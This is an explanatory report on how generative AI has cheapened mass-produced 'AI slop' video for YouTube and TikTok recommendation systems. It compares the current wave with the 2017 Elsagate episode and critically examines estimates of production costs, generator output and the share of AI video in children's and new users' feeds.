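# How generative AI has cheapened mass-produced video and images made for recommendation algorithms since 2023

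## Ranking by engagement and the Elsagate episode of 2017

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video from a short written instruction. Since 2023 it has let one person publish dozens of videos a day. Much of this material goes to YouTube, Facebook and similar platforms, where other software selects what each visitor sees. Producers earn money when people watch, so they tailor their output to what that software selects. Critics call the most cheaply made material "AI slop".

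In 2017, before AI video tools were in common use, parents and journalists found that disturbing videos with familiar cartoon characters were reaching small children in large numbers on YouTube. People online called this Elsagate, after Elsa, the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*. The episode provides a baseline for judging what generative AI has changed.

### How videos reach viewers and money reaches uploaders

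In November 2017, people uploaded 400 hours of video to YouTube every minute (NPR, 2017). A ranking system reduces that pool to the handful of videos one person sees. It typically gathers a few hundred candidates that resemble what this viewer, or others with a similar history, watched before. It then scores them and shows the highest scorers on the home page, beside the current video or next in the queue. According to *Incident 1*, the AI Incident Database's entry on the YouTube Kids app, the "up next" video starts by itself if the viewer picks nothing else. This matters most for the youngest viewers. According to an article on VideoNuze, small children often cannot search or navigate a channel's page, so they find almost everything through recommendations.

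The score is largely a forecast of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, comments and shares. Platforms use engagement because every viewer produces it immediately and for free. They can also survey viewers about whether a video was worth their time, but few people respond, and three-year-olds can't. Engagement is also tied to revenue, since longer viewing leaves room for more advertisements.

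Advertisers pay Google, which owns YouTube, to run advertisements before, during or beside videos. Google shares part of that money with uploaders whose channels belong to the YouTube Partner Program, which has its own thresholds and rules. An uploader's income therefore rises with views, which depend heavily on ranking. Uploaders can try to earn more by making better videos, by making videos that rank higher without being better, or by uploading more videos.

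### Proxy and goal

YouTube cannot directly record a video's value to the viewer, so its system measures and maximises engagement as a proxy for that goal. The proxy–goal gap is how far the engagement earned by the videos the system shows exceeds their value to viewers.

Suppose a three-year-old could watch either of two videos (the figures are invented). One is a four-minute counting song, which the child watches to the end and a parent would judge worthwhile throughout. In the other, cartoon heads float onto the wrong bodies while a little girl cries until the right head arrives. The child watches this one for ten minutes, and the parent would judge three of them worthwhile. Ranking by watch time puts the wrong-heads video first. The gap between minutes watched and minutes the parent would judge worthwhile is seven for that video and zero for the counting song.

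Watch time becomes a less reliable measure of quality when producers learn what holds a toddler's attention and supply it deliberately. If they made only counting songs, it might work well, because children would probably stay longer with the better songs. This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or systems optimise for it. Researchers have since written formal versions, which differ over why the measure fails. Children's video has a further complication, because YouTube records the toddler's behaviour, while the person best placed to judge a video's value is an adult who may be in another room.

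### The Elsagate videos

BBC News' *The disturbing YouTube videos that are tricking children* (2017), an early account, opens with a cartoon that the journalist Laura June noticed her three-year-old daughter watching. It looked like *Peppa Pig*, a British series for preschoolers, but then a dentist appeared with a huge syringe, and Peppa screamed as her teeth came out. The animation was crude but close enough to convince the child. BBC reporters found hundreds of similar videos, with characters from *Frozen*, *Thomas the Tank Engine* and other franchises. One channel, whose titles included "BLOODY ELSA: Frozen Elsa's Arm is Broken by Spiderman", had more than five billion views and ranked among the hundred most watched on YouTube.

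Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, concluded that uploaders of disturbing videos, some probably working for profit, copied the traits of ordinary children's videos so that YouTube would recommend theirs alongside them. Reviewing thousands of videos by hand, they found disturbing ones with innocent thumbnails, and with titles and tags full of the character names that harmless cartoons use. They estimated that only about 1% of the Elsagate-related videos they collected were unsuitable for toddlers, so the disturbing videos sat among mostly innocuous ones.

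Most of the makers stayed anonymous. NPR described obscure companies that made videos quickly and earned their money from advertisements. The New York Times traced one channel of counterfeit cartoons to a website registered in Ho Chi Minh City, where a man working for the site described a team of about 100 people. Other producers used live actors. Tubefilter's *YouTube's Latest Bizarre Trend Has Adults Dressing Up* covered adults who performed skits in Spider-Man and Elsa costumes. The skits had shoddy effects and royalty-free music but no dialogue, so they needed no translation.

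The writer and artist James Bridle gave the fullest description of the production methods in *Something Is Wrong On the Internet* (2017), which traced the "Finger Family", a nursery song that then had at least 17 million versions on YouTube. Producers filled their titles with popular search terms so that their videos would appear in search results and autoplay. One title began "Wrong Heads Disney Wrong Ears Wrong Legs Kids Learn Colors" and went on to add the Finger Family and nursery rhymes. The channel Videogyan combined stock animation, audio tracks and keyword lists into several videos a week. Bounce Patrol, an Australian group of human performers, published about one professionally made video a week, but its titles also cycled through combinations of keywords such as farm animals, safari animals, superheroes and Batman. Bridle did not accuse either channel of anything improper, but worried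 that harmless formulaic videos, parodies meant for adults and violent knock-offs had become so mixed together that neither a child nor a parent could tell them apart.

Bridle's essay appeared in November 2017, two days after a New York Times report on frightening videos inside YouTube Kids, the company's filtered app for children. The newspaper treated the videos mainly as a failure of filtering, while Bridle blamed the system itself. In a passage that Techdirt (2021) reproduces, Bridle attributed the harm to the combination of digital systems and commercial incentives. The essay is good evidence of what YouTube was showing people, but weaker evidence of how and why the videos were made, because Bridle inferred automation from the look of the titles and animation and admitted that he could not tell trolls from businesses or human viewers from bots. BBC reporters had asked several producers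 for interviews and got no reply.

YouTube acted within weeks. In *5 ways we’re toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube*, Wright (2017), the company's vice president of product management, reported that YouTube had closed more than 50 channels in a week and removed thousands of videos under its rules against endangering real children on camera. For videos showing family characters in adult situations, YouTube set age limits and removed advertisements. It had taken advertisements off some 3.5 million videos since June, including satirical ones. Kidscreen's *Dear YouTube family creator community*, an open letter from the company, gave larger totals: hundreds of accounts closed and more than 150,000 videos taken down in a single week. In December YouTube announced plans for stricter criteria on which channels and videos could carry advertisements. None of these totals counts the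 disturbing cartoons separately, but they show how much YouTube could remove once it chose to. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) makes this point when complaining about AI-made children's video.

### What a further fall in cost could add

Mass production for the ranking system came before generative AI. Templates and stock characters had already made each additional children's video cheap to produce, and some successful formats needed hardly any staff. Bridle cites a channel, apparently run by one man, that showed a pair of hands unwrapping toy eggs and had 4,426 videos and almost six billion views. Production still had a minimum cost because someone had to draw or buy the characters, assemble the video or perform in costume. The operation linked to Ho Chi Minh City needed about 100 people. Generative AI lowers the minimum cost, but the effect of cheaper production is harder to establish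 than the fall in cost.

Supply-side optimization pressure is the total effort producers put into making content that scores well in a ranking system. It has three parts.

- **Number of items.** This is how many videos or images producers publish. VideoNuze's article contrasts children's musicians who take between a week and a few months over a video with animated channels that post one to three a day. Small channels count too. Bridle found one with 170 subscribers and very few views, and observed that thousands like it add up.
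- **Number of variants tested.** A producer can try many versions of one idea and keep whichever scores best. The Finger Family with farm animals and the Finger Family with Batman are variants, whereas a Finger Family song and a toy review are separate items.
- **Closeness of aim.** This is how precisely producers fit their work to the metric, for instance by choosing titles from current search terms or lengthening a compilation to gain watch time.

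Cheaper production acts most directly on the first two parts. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study of TikTok and Instagram, cites the news site 404 Media, which likened the practice to a brute-force attack. Producers post large amounts of AI material in the hope that a few pieces go viral. How closely they can aim their material depends more on information than on the price of a video, but testing more variants teaches them what scores well. The study also describes AI agents (programs that carry out a chain of tasks on their own) that can research trends, write posts and schedule them from a single instruction. This description does not establish how many producers rely on such tools.

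Strong pressure to rank well does not have to produce bad videos. Bounce Patrol targeted the same keywords as other channels, but it used trained performers and kept a weekly schedule. Whether producers put extra effort into quality or tricks depends on what each costs and how much each improves a video's ranking.

### What counts as AI slop

AI slop commonly means low-effort, mass-produced, AI-generated content, and each of these traits is a matter of degree. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Slop Matters* that no formal boundary will ever separate slop from other content, and they describe a family resemblance instead. Typical slop looks competent but lacks substance, takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and is easy to mass-produce.

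Ordinary users also disagree about the boundary. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) collected 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop", written on six Reddit forums between January 2023 and October 2025, and sorted what they said into themes. The largest theme, with 305 entries, was complaints about defects in the content, which ranged from fused bodies and misspelt signs to cruelty towards animals and nonsensical plots. Another 110 entries concerned platforms that kept pushing the material into feeds.

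Users disagreed about what counted as slop. Some applied the label to an image because a machine had made it, even if they liked its message and saw no obvious flaw. Some creators objected that the label ignores the human labour in work that combines AI output with careful editing. Others enjoyed the material and either denied that it was slop or praised it as high-quality slop. One user compared it with Elsagate and conceded that even the Elsagate videos had involved some artistry and effort. Li and Banks include this dispute in their definition of slop as AI-generated content that audiences contest, that has defects of these kinds and that is made possible by how platforms work.

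That definition suits a study of attitudes better than a count of videos, because two people can classify the same clip differently. Any estimate of the share of slop in a feed is therefore meaningful only alongside the rule the researchers used to count it. The sample is also skewed, because Li and Banks searched for a derogatory term on forums where people go to discuss the subject, so the ratio of complaints to enjoyment is weak evidence about viewers in general. Elsagate refers to disturbing content in children's videos, while AI slop refers mainly to how something is produced, so a gentle AI-made lullaby could be slop without resembling Elsagate.

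Kommers and colleagues object to treating slop as waste. They argue that people want more, and more specialised, content than human producers can profitably make, and that cheap generation fills the shortage. Even if slop is worth little, ranking by engagement could explain why it keeps spreading, since material can spread because it scores well and earns money, whatever viewers get from it. But their argument does show that content isn't necessarily worthless because it is cheap. A parent who wants a song about a child's own name and favourite digger may be glad of a crude one.

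Whether the proxy–goal gap has widened since 2017 is therefore a separate question from whether cheaper production widened it. The gap could have widened for other reasons, such as a change in what YouTube pays for or the arrival of Shorts, its feed of short vertical videos. Production could also have become far cheaper without widening the gap, if YouTube's ranking and removals kept most of the additional videos out of sight.

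## How the videos are made, what they cost and how many there are

In 2025 Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines, was making cartoons by himself for a YouTube channel with nearly 600,000 subscribers. Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* (2025) describes how he thinks up a short scene about a kitten and its muscular father, generates the characters with ChatGPT, animates them with the Chinese video generator Kling and edits the clips in other software. Each cartoon takes one or two hours, and he finishes one or two a day.

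A person working at that pace still invents every plot and watches every clip, but makers who publish dozens of videos a day have to automate those steps too.

### From choosing a topic to reading the view counts

Makers start by choosing a topic. *Monetizing Generative AI* (Niu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed YouTube tutorials from January to March 2024, in which instructors recommended "niches" that AI tools could fill quickly, such as travel guides, pet advice, motivational quotes and children's stories. By 2025 some makers were getting their ideas from AI tools too. Harwell (2025), in *Making cash off ‘AI slop’*, interviewed a 25-year-old in Phoenix who posts as Infinite Unreality and had asked an AI tool for something that would go viral. The tool suggested a kangaroo at an airport gate, and the video took 15 minutes to make.

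Language models could already write the script in 2024. For KARE 11's *AI animation is being used to target kids on YouTube*, two journalists at the Minneapolis television station followed some of the tutorials and got a complete script from ChatGPT with a one-sentence prompt. Songs for babies need even less text. Bloomberg's *YouTube Creators Find a New Consumer for AI Slop* (2025) opens with Monique Hinton, a YouTuber with more than a million followers, showing how to ask ChatGPT for "simple, repetitive" lyrics with many nonsense words such as "la la" and "na na".

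The pictures have changed the most. In 2023 the best AI video looked muddy and deformed, and makers of children's videos often used still images instead. In one tutorial that Niu and colleagues describe, the maker got a script from Google's chatbot Bard, generated illustrations with the image tool Leonardo.AI and assembled them into a Disney-style story. The KARE 11 journalists combined several tools in much the same way and had a reusable template within a few hours. By mid-2025 text-to-video generators, which turn a written description into a moving clip, had made the still images unnecessary, and their output could pass for real footage. Daryl Anselmo, a video artist in Vancouver, told Harwell that ten seconds of high-quality video took two minutes to generate, down from ten minutes a year earlier.

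Makers used to add sound separately, using a voice generator such as ElevenLabs to read the script aloud. Google's Veo 3, released in 2025, produces sound along with the picture. Most generators still produce silent clips, according to *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026), and many makers therefore still need a separate voice or song.

Someone then has to cut the clips to length and add the sound. The video generator in Hinton's demonstration did this too, turning the lyrics into a colourful video of dancing children and animals within minutes. By November 2026 general-purpose AI models could plan and run the whole production. *StudioBench* (2026) tested such models on video-making tasks without giving them a template, and all of them settled on a similar process of generating shots, inspecting them and editing them together. Video generators supplied between 74%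 and 92% of the finished shots. Because the test measured ability, it doesn't show how many mass producers work this way.

Another method is to have an AI model write a program that draws an animation frame by frame, which requires no video generator. People began asking Claude Opus 5.5 to do this after Anthropic released it in September 2026, and other leading models could soon do the same. *After One-Click Video* (2026) comes from a team that has made short videos professionally for over ten years and can make three to five a day with this method, with a person checking each one.

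Whether anyone finds a video depends on its title, thumbnail and description. The 2024 tutorials taught people to get keywords and titles from ChatGPT or from search tools such as VidIQ. Some makers hardly check the results. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) examined 26 channels that published AI-written political news in English and Russian, mixing real events with invented ones. At least one posted video descriptions that still contained the chatbot's suggestions for further edits. Several channel banners had garbled lettering.

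Producers often automate publishing as well as writing and video generation, according to Carla Engelbrecht, who has worked on children's media for Sesame Street and PBS Kids (Sullivan, 2026, *AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding Children’s Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed*). The news channels that DFRLab studied posted on matching schedules, and eight of them paused and restarted together.

Finally, makers plan the next batch around the videos that drew views. The ADM+S Centre's *Behind “AI slop”* (2026) summarises fieldwork with makers in China between 2023 and 2025. These makers studied videos that had already gone viral, worked out a formula, tried it on a small scale and abandoned it if few people watched. They also ran several accounts at once. Patrik Wikström, one of the researchers, told Harwell that some of the trends they chased lasted only three or four days.

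DFRLab may have observed the same practice from outside. Several of the channels it studied concentrated on Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer of 2025, then moved together to Ukraine and later to Iran. The lab considers this pattern consistent with testing which topics earn the most engagement, but the news also changed over those months and could have led any news channel to make the same shifts. The Chinese fieldwork is better evidence that makers learn from testing variants, because the researchers had access to the makers.

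### The trade in tutorials

Newcomers can learn all of this from people who earn money by teaching it. Niu and colleagues collected 49,008 YouTube videos that matched keywords about AI tools and making money. From these they identified 47 independent English-language channels that specialised in the subject, and analysed 377 of the channels' tutorials, which had about 22.4 million views in total.

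The largest group of tutorials, 106 (28%), taught how to make videos on trending or educational topics. Blog posts were the subject of 94, and graphic designs for T-shirts, mugs and similar goods were the subject of 85. Smaller groups covered e-books, newsletters, websites and invented influencers, and 18 tutorials explained how to reformat existing videos, for instance by translating someone else's clip and giving it a new voice. The researchers' agreement when sorting tutorials into these groups was only moderate, so the exact ranking is not very reliable.

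Nearly half the tutorials (181) recommended affiliate links, which pay a commission when a viewer clicks to a seller's site and buys something. Another 149 recommended selling AI-made products or services. Only 93 recommended memberships or a share of platform revenue, such as payments from YouTube's Partner Program, but this was the usual way to make money from trending videos. For those videos, the instructors advised making and uploading in bulk so that small earnings would add up. In a third of the tutorials, the instructor used a complete AI-written text without checking it.

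These lessons date from early 2024, and the sample includes only specialists, so we can't tell from it how many viewers went on to make anything. Later tutorials focused on videos for small children. Sullivan describes one from about the beginning of 2025 that promised "many millionaires" from AI cartoons and drew more than 335,000 views. Hinton reportedly claimed that people could make hundreds of dollars a day with baby videos, though Gizmodo considered the figure partly bluster. According to YPulse's *YouTube channels are targeting the youngest audience with AI content*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, the makers attributed such earnings to posting more often.

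Teachers' claims are poor evidence of what makers earn, because teachers get paid whether or not their students' videos succeed. Adele, a 20-year-old in Florida, showed Harwell that one AI video had earned $886 in four days. Adele also had roughly 70 subscribers paying $29 a month for video-making guides, which brings in about $2,000 a month even without a viral hit. Other makers sell handbooks or the exact prompts behind a successful clip. 404 Media found an industry of vendors offering makers templates, stock clips and the services of low-wage video editors in poorer countries.

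A maker who finds a successful format has a reason to sell it through tutorials, and each buyer can then produce more of the same. One stay-at-home mother told ADM+S Centre researchers that the work costs almost nothing and needs only a phone. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Sargodha, Pakistan, makes AI cartoons and sing-along songs full time. In The New York Times' *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026), Hassan defends the videos' busy visual effects as normal for children's television.

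### How many videos one channel publishes

Kate Knibbs of Wired spent weeks in early 2024 looking for AI-made children's channels. She told KARE 11 that the channels she found had each produced dozens of videos in less than a year.

Jo Jo Funland, a channel of AI-made children's videos, opened on 5 August 2025. Engelbrecht, in *5 Kinds of "Educational" AI Slop to Watch Out For*, counted 7,770 videos there by 20 January 2026, an average of 46 a day. By March it had passed 10,000. Sullivan contrasts this with Sesame Street, which has published about 3,900 videos in its 20 years on YouTube, a number Jo Jo Funland would reach in 85 days at 46 a day.

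Engelbrecht found three similar channels with hardly any searching. The last column of the table divides each channel's views by its videos.

| Channel | Opened | Videos | Total views | Views per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo Jo Funland | 5 August 2025 | 7,770 | 3.1 million | 399 |
| Animals Tots | 1 August 2025 | 7,860 | 2.3 million | 293 |
| Bright Tunes | 24 August 2025 | 3,463 | 680,000 | 196 |
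| LalaloonyTV | 6 August 2025 | 4,053 | 1.5 million | 370 |

Publishing thousands of videos doesn't guarantee a large audience. Together the four channels had 23,146 videos and about 7.6 million views. Engelbrecht also describes a single AI-made video, about a baby and a dinosaur at a window, that drew nearly 21 million views in two weeks.

These four channels are extreme cases, chosen because they publish so much. Neither Engelbrecht nor Sullivan identifies who runs Jo Jo Funland, so its output per person cannot be calculated. Identified makers produce videos more slowly. Luis Talavera, a loan officer in Idaho, told Harwell he made 91 videos in his spare time in the two weeks after his first viral success. A typical maker in the Chinese fieldwork could produce more than 50 a week, according to the ADM+S Centre.

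Even these rates are far higher than careful work allows. Pete Kelly, who runs the YouTube channel History Time, complained to 404 Media that someone with AI can now do in a day what used to take six months. The two kinds of video may differ greatly in quality, but they compete for the same places in a feed.

### How many clips the generators produce

Coignion and colleagues, who study AI video's environmental footprint, estimated in November 2026 that text-to-video services generate 6.2 to 9.5 billion videos a year. The estimate includes videos that people never upload.

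For 54 days between February and April 2026, the researchers recorded the public feed of Sora, OpenAI's video app, which gained about 61,000 videos a day. They also monitored a counter on the home page of HeyGen, another video service, and found that it rose by about 304,000 a day. At these rates, the two services would produce about 133 million videos a year.

Next they added figures that six other companies had published, scaling each to a full year. Kling, Google's Veo, MiniMax, Vidu and Higgsfield came to about 2.3 billion clips in total. Elon Musk's company xAI had reported 1.245 billion clips in 30 days from its generator, Grok Imagine. The tool produces about four variations for each prompt, so the researchers divided by four, which gave 3.8 billion for the year. These sums give the lower figure of 6.2 billion. For the upper figure they added 3.3 billion to allow for growth at xAI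 and for services without a usable count, including those of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The researchers acknowledge that the ByteDance portion is a guess based on its competitors.

Only about 2% of the lower figure comes from direct measurement, and about 60% comes from a single company's disclosure. Some clips may be counted twice, because HeyGen and Higgsfield also sell access to other companies' models. Other factors lower the total. The Sora count includes only public videos, several large services opened during 2026, and the estimate excludes talking-head avatars and AI edits of existing footage. It also excludes animations drawn by model-written programs, because these don't use a video generator.

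The researchers' central estimate of 7.16 billion generated videos a year can't be converted into a number of AI videos on YouTube. Judging by Sora's feed, generated clips average about 6.5 seconds, so a 30-second short would use about five of them even if its maker discarded none. A clip made to amuse a friend may never reach a feed. YouTube reported more than 20 million uploads a day in April 2025, or roughly 7.3 billion a year, but a random sample of YouTube videos averaged 615 seconds. At those lengths, a year of generated clips contains about 1% as much footage as a year of YouTube uploads.

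### How many views cover the cost

Coignion and colleagues cite a service that in 2026 charged between $0.072 and $1.50 for a clip of five to eight seconds. At those prices, a 30-second short made from six five-second clips would cost between $1.73 and $36 if the maker generated each clip four times, for a total of 24, and kept the best versions. This estimate assumes that the script, voice and editing software add nothing to the cost and that the maker works for free.

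Revenue is harder to estimate because YouTube pays a share of advertising income, not a set price per view. The example therefore uses two rates from elsewhere and assumes that YouTube's lies between them. Whang (2026), in *Can You Get Rich Quick Off A.I. Slop?*, reports that a company called Affiliate Network offered makers of AI videos about $2 per thousand views. PPC Land puts payments from TikTok's Creator Fund at two to four cents per thousand, and the example uses three.

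In this example, one animator makes the conventional short in a week for $1,000. Both numbers are invented, although a week is the shortest production time that VideoNuze's article gives for children's musicians.

| 30-second short | Cost | Views needed at $2 per thousand | Views needed at $0.03 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, lowest clip price, one take | $0.43 | 216 | 14,400 |
| AI, lowest clip price, four takes | $1.73 | 864 | 57,600 |
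| AI, highest clip price, four takes | $36 | 18,000 | 1.2 million |
| Conventional animation | $1,000 | 500,000 | 33.3 million |

With four takes, the AI short costs between 28 and about 580 times less than the animated one. Published savings on more ambitious productions are smaller. In *How Chinese short dramas became AI content machines* (2026), an executive at the short-drama platform FlexTV says that AI cuts the cost of a North American production, normally about $200,000, by 80% to 90%. The Chinese company Zeelin, cited by Gizmodo, says its AI dramas cost a tenth as much as dramas with actors. Both figures come from the companies themselves and concern live action, where a longer story still needs planning and editing. Output can be very large even with these smaller savings. According to Sixth Tone, producers released about 128,000 short dramas in China in the first quarter of 2026,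 and AI-generated content made up 95% of them.

The example's least realistic assumption is that labour is free. If we assume instead that each short takes an hour, as the quickest of Garilao's clips do, and that an hour of work is worth $5, the four-take short at the lowest clip price costs $6.73 rather than $1.73. It then needs about 3,400 views at the higher rate to break even. The labour costs nearly three times as much as the clips, so a maker in this position would save more by skipping the checking than by finding a cheaper generator.

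By the same arithmetic, a high-volume channel might publish flawed footage because retakes could cost more than the video would earn. At $2 per thousand views, Jo Jo Funland's average of about 400 views would bring in 80 cents a video. If its videos cost as much to make as the one in the example, 80 cents would cover one take of each clip but not four. The channel's real costs and revenue could be quite different.

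Averages also don't show how much a single hit can earn. The dinosaur video's 21 million views would earn $42,000 at the higher rate, enough to pay for about 24,000 four-take shorts at the lowest clip price. At the lower rate they would earn $630, enough for about 360. A maker can lose money on nearly every video and still profit if hits come often enough.

### What still costs money

Computing power remains an expense. Coignion and colleagues cite a measurement of roughly 90 watt-hours for one short generated video, nearly 30 times what an image takes. The maker known as Infinite Unreality told Harwell in 2025 that a single ten-second rendering cost about $7.50 and that the daily budget for AI fees was $100. At that price, even a one-take version of the 30-second short would cost about $22.50. Anselmo, who makes elaborate experimental films, pays thousands of dollars a month.

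Failed attempts add to these bills because many services charge for every generation. Anselmo once had the software generate ten versions of a monster made of leftover spinach and kept one. Makers of baby videos can be less choosy, but they still pay for any clips they discard.

A new YouTube channel also takes time to earn money, because it gets no advertising revenue until it meets the Partner Program's thresholds. If YouTube later closes the channel, its owner loses the work put into it. TikTok makers can save time by paying others to set up accounts and cash out their earnings. 404 Media found these services on sale alongside the templates and voice tools.

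The companies that run the generators also have costs. Coignion and colleagues calculated that renting the processors to generate one eight-second clip at moderate resolution cost between $0.30 and $1.20 in 2026. The lowest retail price, about seven cents, probably buys a shorter or rougher clip.

OpenAI closed Sora's website and app in April 2026, soon after the researchers finished recording its feed. They cite the closure as a sign that use of AI video can shrink quickly, and suggest that the expense of running such services may limit their growth. That is plausible, but the closure alone does not show that OpenAI closed Sora because of cost. The closure also had little effect on the total supply, because Sora's public feed accounted for about 22 million videos a year, less than 0.5% of the lower estimate, and makers could move to several competing generators.

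## How much AI-generated video YouTube shows to children and new users

The amount of AI-generated video produced is a poor guide to how much of it a child or a new user sees on YouTube. News reports tend to confuse three quantities: AI-generated video's share of uploads, its share of recommendations, and its share of viewing time. These can differ widely, because a channel can publish dozens of videos a day that YouTube hardly ever recommends, and a viewer can stop watching a recommended video after two seconds.

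Most published figures for YouTube concern recommendations. Journalists and a software company produced them by scrolling through a feed and counting.

### Recommendations after children's videos

The most quoted figure about children comes from Arijeta Lajka's February 2026 article in The New York Times. Over several weeks, the newspaper played videos from popular children's channels such as CoComelon, Bluey and Ms. Rachel at different times of day, using a private browser, which starts without a viewing history. It then scrolled through the Shorts that YouTube recommended, 15 minutes at a time, and reviewed more than 1,000 videos.

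In one of these sessions, which followed CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. The newspaper published no percentage for the other sessions or for all 1,000 videos combined. It also did not report how many videos the CoComelon session contained, but the number was probably small. If every video lasted 30 seconds, the maximum length of the AI clips, and the reporter watched each to the end, the session contained 30 videos. In a sample of that size, a result of 40% (12 of 30) is compatible with a true share between about 25% and 58%.

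At the same pace, 1,000 videos would fill more than 30 sessions, and a newspaper choosing from that many is likely to print a striking one. The figure is good evidence of what a toddler could see in 15 minutes at worst, but weak evidence of what toddlers see on average.

People often quote the 40% figure as an average. At a webinar in July 2026, transcribed in Brookings' *Behind the Screen* (2026), Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay said that 40% of the videos YouTube recommended after popular preschool shows contained AI-generated content. She credited the Times but did not mention that the figure came from a single session.

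The newspaper's method of identifying AI video was more careful than most. Its staff checked every video by hand for YouTube's "altered or synthetic content" label and for visual errors, then used detection software. Some clips could fool a casual viewer, so the count may have missed a few. Videos counted even if only some of their visuals were AI-generated, so the 40% measures AI use rather than poor quality.

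A private browser can't reproduce the feed of a child who has been watching for months. Allison Sims, a mother in Texas, gave the Times some evidence of what one child watched. Sims often used her own YouTube account to play Ms. Rachel and The Wiggles for her two-year-old daughter, who soon worked out how to scroll through Shorts. Sims later found disturbing clips in the watch history, and the videos she shared with the newspaper included AI-generated ones. This confirms that small children watch such videos, but one family's experience isn't enough to tell how common it is.

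### The first 500 Shorts on a new account

For its *AI Slop Report*, published in November 2025, Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software with AI features, opened a new YouTube account and went through the first 500 Shorts in the feed. It counted 104 AI-generated videos (21%) and 165 "brainrot" videos (33%), which it defines as compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality videos that are often made with AI.

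The two groups overlap, but Kapwing doesn't give the size of the overlap, so between 165 and 269 of the 500 videos belonged to at least one of them. Kapwing says that 21–33% of YouTube's feed may be AI slop or brainrot. The two percentages come from separate counts, though the range can be mistaken for a margin of error.

It is also unclear whether the 104 videos are a count of all AI-generated videos or only of slop. Kapwing calls them "AI-generated" in the YouTube report but "AI brainrot" in a later report on TikTok. It defines slop as careless, low-quality content, so a count of slop should leave out some carefully made videos that a count of all AI-generated video would include.

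The 500 videos weren't a random sample, because they all came from one feed that could change as the tester scrolled. A random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, giving a range of 17% to 25%. The first 16 videos included neither AI slop nor brainrot. If every video had a 21% chance of being AI-generated, the first 16 would include none in only about one in 40 tests. After those 16 videos, the proportion rose steadily, according to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*.

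The tester may have contributed to the rise. Li and Banks explain that platforms treat a like or a share of AI-generated content as a sign that the user wants more of it. Watching for longer can have the same effect, and someone who has to decide whether a clip is AI-generated will probably spend longer on the doubtful ones. Stanusch and colleagues avoided this problem on TikTok and Instagram by studying search results, which depend less on a user's past behaviour than feeds do. In June 2025 they reviewed the top 30 results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, while on Instagram they found only 13 such posts. However, children too young to type rarely see search results.

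YouTube told Forbes that Kapwing's report was isolated and unverified, and that new users receive a varied mix of videos so that the system can discover their interests and adjust. If so, a new account's feed is a poor guide to what established users see. Forbes therefore ran its own test on an account that had been in use for a long time. Its staff played 200 Shorts in a row, and 35 of them (17.5%) were AI-generated, according to *YouTube的AI生死局* (2026), the Chinese version of Forbes' profile of YouTube and its chief executive, Neal Mohan.

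With 200 videos the margin of error is about five points, so the difference between this result and Kapwing's 21% could be due to chance. The result weakens YouTube's objection, since an established account received nearly as much AI-generated video as a new one. But Forbes, like Kapwing, tested only one account, and a user's history can raise or lower the share. Neither test used a child's account or started from children's videos.

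Other outlets then overstated Kapwing's result. The Daily Dot's *Make it stop* said in its headline that 20% of YouTube videos were AI slop, but Kapwing had measured the share of recommendations. LA School Report described the figure as 21% of "YouTube's feed", although feeds differ between users. The research firm Omdia estimated in January 2026 that YouTube held about 29 billion videos, according to Forbes. Supplying 1% of that total would take 29,000 channels with 10,000 videos each, roughly as many as Jo Jo Funland had by March.

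### The same test on TikTok

In June 2026 Kapwing published a similar test of TikTok, *The TikTok AI Slop Report*. Kapwing staff opened a new account in May and classified 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as AI slop, nearly three times the share they had found on YouTube.

The difference is too large to be chance, but the platforms may not explain all of it. The tests were seven months apart, and AI video improved and spread during that time. For TikTok, Kapwing counted any video with obvious AI-generated visuals, as well as low-quality compilations with AI-written scripts and AI voices. Kapwing doesn't mention such compilations in its YouTube report. Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* adds that the 59% comes from a single account and that Kapwing has a commercial interest in the subject.

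Kapwing also reviewed 10,742 videos on TikTok's pages for popular hashtags, which it grouped into 20 categories. The Kids category had the highest share of AI slop, at 1,147 of 2,000 videos (57%). Within that category, 97 of 100 videos for #cartoonkids were AI slop, compared with about one in ten for #babytok. The share was below 2% in fashion, music and fitness, probably because a generator can replace a cartoon character more easily than a person whom viewers follow for their looks or skill.

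The 57% is an average over the hashtags Kapwing chose, and choosing other hashtags would have changed it. Hashtag pages show the videos TikTok features under a label, which may not be the ones children watch.

Counts of "obvious" AI visuals will also become less reliable as generators improve. Extra limbs and garbled lettering will become rarer, so a reviewer who relies on such errors could record a falling share of AI video even while the true share rises.

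### Popular channels and their estimated income

Kapwing also looked at whole channels in its YouTube report, rather than the individual videos that feed tests count. It used lists of the 100 top trending channels in each country. According to The Daily Dot, the lists covered 15,000 channels, and Kapwing classified 278 of them, or 1.9%, as AI slop. Those 278 channels together had more than 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers.

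The 278 channels' 63 billion views are few by YouTube's standards. YouTube's *Neal Mohan at Cannes Lions 2025* (2025) puts average views of Shorts at more than 200 billion a day, so Shorts gets 63 billion views in less than eight hours. Even if the 278 channels had received all their views in the previous 90 days, those views would equal only about 0.35% of Shorts views in that period. The true share for AI-generated video must be higher, because Kapwing's figure leaves out every channel below its country's top 100 and every channel that mixes AI with other material. Still, the channel data provide no evidence that a fifth of all viewing goes to AI slop.

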